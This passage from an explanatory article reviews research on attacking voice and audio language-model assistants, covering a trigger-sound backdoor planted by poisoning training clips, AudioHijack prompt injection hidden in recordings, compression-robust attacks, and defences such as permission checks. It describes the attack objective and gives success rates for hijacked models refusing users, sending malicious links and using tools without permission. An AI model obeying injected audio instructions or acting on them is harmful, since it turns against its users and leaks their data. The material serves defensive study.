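Altering 10% of the clips with the target label made the attack work 97.0% of the time when the clips were chosen at random, and 99.8% when they were the ones the attacker's model rated most similar to "activate". (The paper's abstract describes this 10% as a share of the training data.) The choice of clips mattered much more at 5%, where the success rates were 21.0% and 79.5%. The horn was 20 decibels quieter than the speech. When the team made it another 20 decibels quieter at test time, the attack still worked 67% of the time.

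An attacker could play the horn while someone else is speaking, which the raised-pitch backdoor in the previous section did not allow. But the team added the horn digitally, so its effect when played in a room is unknown. The attacker also has to alter the training data and know the victim's network design and training method, none of which becomes easier when the finished model runs on a device.

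### AudioHijack

An audio language model receives the user's instructions and the material it should work on through the same input. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material. For example, a user may ask an assistant to summarise a recording that an attacker has altered to make the assistant send an email.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, developed such an attack and named it AudioHijack. The attacker can change the recording but doesn't know what the user will ask. The attacker chooses a response r, such as the text of a tool call, and looks for an altered recording x′ that minimises

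average over c of L( M(x′, c), r ) + α × D(x′) + β × max( κ − W, 0 )

- c is one of 100 sample instructions from users, and M is the audio language model. Averaging over many instructions makes the recording work with new ones.
- D measures how far the recording is from the original with a natural echo added. The attack changes the sound through short filters that imitate echoes, so listeners may take the change for the acoustics of a room.
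- W is the attention the model gives to the recording, meaning how heavily it weighs that part of its input when it produces the response. The last term penalises any value below κ.

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 open models with full knowledge of their weights, then tested each altered recording with 100 new instructions. They tried six kinds of misbehaviour, including refusing to help, giving the user a malicious link and using tools without permission. Success rates averaged across the models were between 79% and 96%. The exception was SpeechGPT, on which attacks that did not involve tools worked only 15–42% of the time. The team attributes this to the model's small vocabulary of 1,000 sound units, which leaves less room for fine adjustments.

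Three of the models could use tools, with these success rates:

| Unauthorised action | Ultravox | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
| Read the calendar and email it to the attacker | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The ranges cover two ways of writing the target response. Voxtral-Mini did better on the last task because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

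These results come from open models that the team ran itself. The team also sent recordings that had already worked on a local model, 50 for each kind of misbehaviour, to cloud voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI. The recordings triggered unauthorised tool use 58% of the time on Microsoft's agent and 65% on Mistral's smaller one. The team had designed the attacks on closely related open versions of these two agents. The rate was 41% on Mistral's larger agent, which shares only the part that processes sound with the model the team had used. Because the team had selected successful recordings, a new recording would probably succeed less often.

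Voxtral-Mini, Phi-4-Multimodal and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-3n are meant for mobile devices, but no results exist for any model running on a phone or speaker. A phone might run a more heavily quantized version, which could weaken an attack designed on the original. The team also fed every recording to the models digitally. If the recordings were played aloud, the room would add its own echo to the simulated one, and the attack might fail.

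The recordings were also much longer than a wake word. The standard length was 15 seconds, and at 7.5 seconds the success rate on Voxtral-Mini fell to as low as 63% for some kinds of misbehaviour. Altering 15 seconds of a longer recording made Gemma-3n report that it could not hear anything 97% of the time when the recording lasted one minute and 58% of the time when it lasted ten. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the success rate to 89%.

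Chen and colleagues reported the problem to Microsoft and Mistral AI and sent them examples. The paper mentions no response from either company.

AudioHijack requires a model's weights, which the attackers got from public releases. The attack also worked on cloud versions of the same models, so whether the weights were public mattered more than where the model ran. To attack a private model on a phone, an attacker would first have to extract it. Chen and colleagues say their attacks don't transfer well between model families, so a vendor with its own private model would probably gain some protection.

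Recordings that people send each other usually pass through lossy compression, which can remove adversarial changes. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) made their changes in the internal representation of a neural audio compressor, expecting other compressors to preserve them too. Their attack worked 85.5% of the time on average after moderate compression with Opus, a format used in messaging apps and internet calls. A standard attack prepared for compression in the same way never exceeded 26%. These tests were also digital and required the target's weights, but they suggest that compression alone is not a reliable defence.

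### Who spoke, to whom, and with what authority

*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of audio agents on local devices by Wang and colleagues, mainly distinguishes recognising speech correctly from establishing where it came from, whether the speaker was addressing the device, and whether the assistant should let that speaker order the action. An assistant that transcribes "unlock the front door" perfectly may still be wrong to obey it, because the speaker could be a visitor, a child, an actor on television, or the owner talking to someone in the hall.

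A voice assistant needs separate checks for who is speaking, whether they are addressing it, and whether they are allowed to give the command. Speaker verification can help identify the speaker, although a cloned voice may fool it. A wake word is some evidence that the speech is meant for the assistant, but a television can play it too. Permission depends on rules the owner sets, which the assistant can't infer from the audio. A guest may be allowed to turn on the lights but not to disarm the alarm, even if the assistant knows who is speaking.

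Wang and colleagues also point out that an assistant with a memory can carry an error into later conversations. One in-car system in their survey stores a driver's preferences between sessions. If such an assistant stored a false statement from the radio as the owner's wish, it might act on that statement days later, when there was no suspicious sound left to detect.

The survey describes DESAMO, a smart-home assistant that runs an audio language model on a small computer in the home and controls devices directly, without a cloud connection. This design can keep conversations at home, but no server rechecks a request before the system acts on it.

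### SELMA and speech without a wake word

Device-directed speech detection tries to determine whether someone is talking to the assistant, with or without a wake word. Apple has studied it as a way to let people speak to an assistant more naturally. In *Multimodal Data and Resource Efficient Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Foundation Models*, Wagner, Churchill and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to devices with only one language model available. They trained on at most 80,000 examples and left the language model unchanged so that other features could share it.

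A detector needs both the words and the way they sound to decide whether speech is meant for the device. "Can you turn that down?" could be addressed to a smart speaker or to another person. A follow-up study, *A Multimodal Approach to Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Language Models* (Wagner, Churchill and colleagues, 2024), gave a language model the sound, the transcript and signals from the speech recogniser. This reduced the equal error rate by up to 39% compared with the transcript alone and by up to 61% compared with the sound alone. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates are equal.

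In *SELMA*, the same group (Wagner, Churchill and colleagues, 2025) combined three jobs in one audio language model with about 8 billion parameters. One part turns the sound into a sequence of numerical descriptions and adds their average as a summary of the whole clip. The language model receives these along with a written question, which can cover both what the person said and whether the clip contains the wake phrase. The model writes a transcript, then answers yes or no, and the probability of "yes" serves as the detection score.

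| Task | Measure | Best separate model tested | SELMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake-word detection | Equal error rate | 0.33% | 0.12% |
| Device-directed speech | Equal error rate | 10.00% | 7.78% |
| Transcription | Word error rate | 10.1% | 12.5% |

SELMA made fewer detection errors than the separate models but more transcription errors. It covers only the steps before choosing an action, which Wagner and colleagues left to future work.

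If a design like this let users make requests without repeating a wake word each time, an attacker could no longer silence the assistant by masking that one known word, because the evidence of a request would be spread over the whole sentence.

A wake word makes it far easier for an assistant to decide whether speech is meant for it. SELMA's equal error rate was about 65 times higher for detecting device-directed speech than for detecting wake words, though the two tests used different recordings. In a hypothetical household that spoke 1,000 sentences a day near the device but not to it, a false-acceptance rate of 7.78% would mean about 78 false activations a day. A vendor could set a stricter threshold, but the assistant would then ignore more genuine requests.

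SELMA is also much too large to run all day on a battery, with roughly two million times as many parameters as the small always-on network in Apple's 2017 design. A phone would still need a small detector to decide when to run the large model. That detector could detect any speech instead of a wake word, but an attacker who made it miss the user's voice would still keep the assistant from responding.

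Third, the checks are no longer independent. In a chain of separate models, a sound that fools the wake-word detector may still fail to fool the speech recogniser. SELMA uses the same network for both jobs, so one adversarial sound might produce both a false transcript and a false "yes". The model also produces the transcript first and can use it when answering the second question, so an error in the transcript may cause an error in the answer.

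Wagner and colleagues did not test SELMA against adversarial audio. They built it from a version of Qwen-Audio, one of the models that the AudioHijack attack steered successfully. Apple's further training changed the model, so the attack may not work on SELMA, but the shared origin is a good reason for testing SELMA against it.

### Confirmation and permission checks

All three designs produce a structured action that ordinary software can check before it is carried out, without analysing the sound again. In Sesame, the owner marks some functions as sensitive. A request to turn on a lamp goes through at once, but "open the door" brings up a dialogue box in a phone app, and the door stays shut until the owner approves. An attacker who plays a perfect recording of the command would still need the phone to open the door.

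Sesame depends on a model recognising which requests are sensitive, and the model misses some. On spoken test commands, the model identified 66–70% of the sensitive ones for Alexa and 88–90% for Google's assistant, depending on how finely Woszczyk and colleagues divided the functions. They ran no attacks, and an attacker with the same app could try different wordings until one got past the check, so real protection could be worse than these figures suggest.

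The harm from such a miss depends on what the check controls. If the same label decides both whether to ask for permission and what to do, mistaking "open the door" for a lamp command only turns on a lamp. If Sesame only screens the request and a separate assistant then interprets it, the door may open without confirmation. It is therefore safer for the tool that operates the lock to require approval for every unlock command, whatever words or sounds led to it.

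Prompting the language model to detect or resist attacks works less well. When Chen and colleagues had Voxtral-Mini check its own responses for signs of hijacking, it detected only 28% of attacks. Adding a warning with examples to the model's instructions reduced most attack success rates by less than seven percentage points. A classifier that examined the model's attention detected 93% of attacks, but only 69% when the attackers knew about it and made their recording draw less of that attention.

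Voxtral-Mini's confirmation prompts prevented some emails, but they appeared only when the model generated them, and an attacker could optimize a recording to make them less likely. A rule in ordinary software would require confirmation every time. That software should also use the actual tool call to write the confirmation message, because a message from a hijacked model might describe an email to a stranger as a calendar update.

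A spoken "yes" is weak confirmation, because anyone who can play "unlock the door" near a speaker can also play "yes". Woszczyk and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Alexa let developers require a spoken PIN and that Google offered a spoken challenge, but that neither company enforced such checks. Other people can overhear a spoken PIN, and an attacker who has recorded it can play it back. Approval on a phone is harder to fake with sound, but it removes much of the benefit of voice control for people who can't easily reach or use a phone.

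People who get too many confirmation requests also learn to approve them without reading. A sensible rule would therefore require confirmation only when an action could do serious harm, and judging that may take more detail than the function's name. For example, Google's documentation recommends a second check for a function called LockUnlock, but locking a door by mistake is usually a nuisance, while unlocking it could let in a burglar. An owner might reasonably let anyone lock the door by voice but require approval to unlock it.
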